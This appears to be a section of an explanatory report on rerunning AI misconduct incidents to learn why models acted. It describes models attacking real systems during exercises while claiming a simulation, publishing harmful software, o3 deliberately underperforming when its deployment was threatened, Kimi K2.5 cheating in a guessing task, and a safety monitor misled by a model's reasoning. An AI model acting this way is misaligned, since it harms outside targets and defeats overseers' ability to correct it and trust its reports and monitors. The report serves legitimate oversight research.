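The internal research model's 5.5% shows that good conduct can also happen by chance. In the real run, the model recognised a real company, declared it off limits and stopped, but in most reruns from the same point it kept going. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

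A neutral opening sentence, used as a placebo, raised the model's stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so the statement that the target was real had a large effect of its own. When instructions let the model end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target.

### A stated belief in a simulation

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository while repeatedly writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July, the company said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said.

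In one of the experiments that led to the change, researchers showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, so the model was able to recognise the evidence. During the incident, however, it had clearly done so for only 1% of its actions.

Adding signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

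Reminding the model which systems were part of the exercise stopped it in 90% of reruns if the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns in between. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already started. That possibility also makes the reruns harder to interpret, since each began with a long record of the model's earlier misconduct.

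Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. Tools that read the model's internal activity gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic calls inconclusive.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, generally behaved less harmfully in reruns, although Opus 5 did worse than the original model in one case. In new simulations of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which this time was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a separate incident, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The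 institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

### Intent or confusion

An edited rerun can show what a model responds to, but researchers disagree about how much it reveals about the model's reasons. The researchers who studied Kimi K2.5's whistleblowing also examined a mathematics test in which two other models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, sometimes did badly on purpose. A document in the test warned that a model scoring above 50% would lose its mathematical knowledge and not be deployed. The models might have been protecting themselves, or they might have thought the user wanted a low score.

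The researchers made two edits to the test that kept the threat but made it clearer that it was not a hint to do badly. One edit moved the warning into a list of past changes, with a note that the developers had not meant the model to see it. Both models then mostly stopped failing deliberately, which suggested that they had mistaken the threat for a hint.

A researcher who had worked on earlier tests of o3 objected that developers can nearly always find some edit that makes misconduct disappear, even in a model that really has bad aims. In the earlier tests, o3 did badly on purpose when a high score threatened its use or its abilities, but not when a high score had other consequences. Ordinary confusion would not obviously produce that pattern.

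The researchers replied that they had designed their edits for R1, to address only confusion about the user's wishes, and then applied them to o3 unchanged, without searching for edits that worked. They also pointed out that the prompt told o3 the test would decide whether it could be deployed. Only a threat about its deployment would conflict with that statement, so confusion could still explain the pattern.

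The critic then produced results from versions without the sentence. In many of them, o3 still did worse when the threat concerned its own future, and the control consequences had no significant effect. One author accepted that this answered the objection, though the two sides still disagreed about how much of o3's behavior it explained. Confusion still explains R1's behavior well, but it probably doesn't fully explain o3's.

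A model may also have no stable reason for what it did. In a number-guessing task from the same study, Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs. When the researchers restarted one of those runs just after its first paragraph of reasoning, it cheated in 25 of 29 attempts. A chance difference in that paragraph had made cheating likely before the model had done anything in the task.

Anthropic's incidents raise similar questions. Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked permission, which is consistent with having misunderstood what the exercise allowed. But it hardly ever checked, and when researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always admitted that nobody had. Simple confusion explains Mythos 5's behaviour less well, because the model usually carried on even when it wrote that the target might be real. A strong tendency to finish the task, and to interpret evidence in ways that favoured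 finishing it, could explain both results without a hidden plan.

### Hidden aims and outside checks

Real conversations include details that invented tests leave out, but nobody knows how many faults those conversations contain. Williams and colleagues have the same grader count faults in simulated and real replies, then compare the counts. If the grader misses a kind of misconduct in both, the forecast from the simulated replies will still look accurate.

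This is especially a problem with a model that hides its aims, because the graders rely partly on its written reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not, because the model's claim that everything was simulated had misled it. But Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, so they show little about how well reruns would work against a model that was trying to hide.

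Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can rerun. OpenAI's main study used chats only from people who had allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others. Rare misconduct that depends on a company's confidential documents could therefore be missing from the sample.

Outside researchers depend on what developers choose to share. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The three reviewers work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and they expect different terms in future. For the security incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to records and staff for an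 initial eight weeks. Anthropic has also published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can check its interpretation of what the model wrote, but they would need access to Mythos 5 to repeat the reruns.
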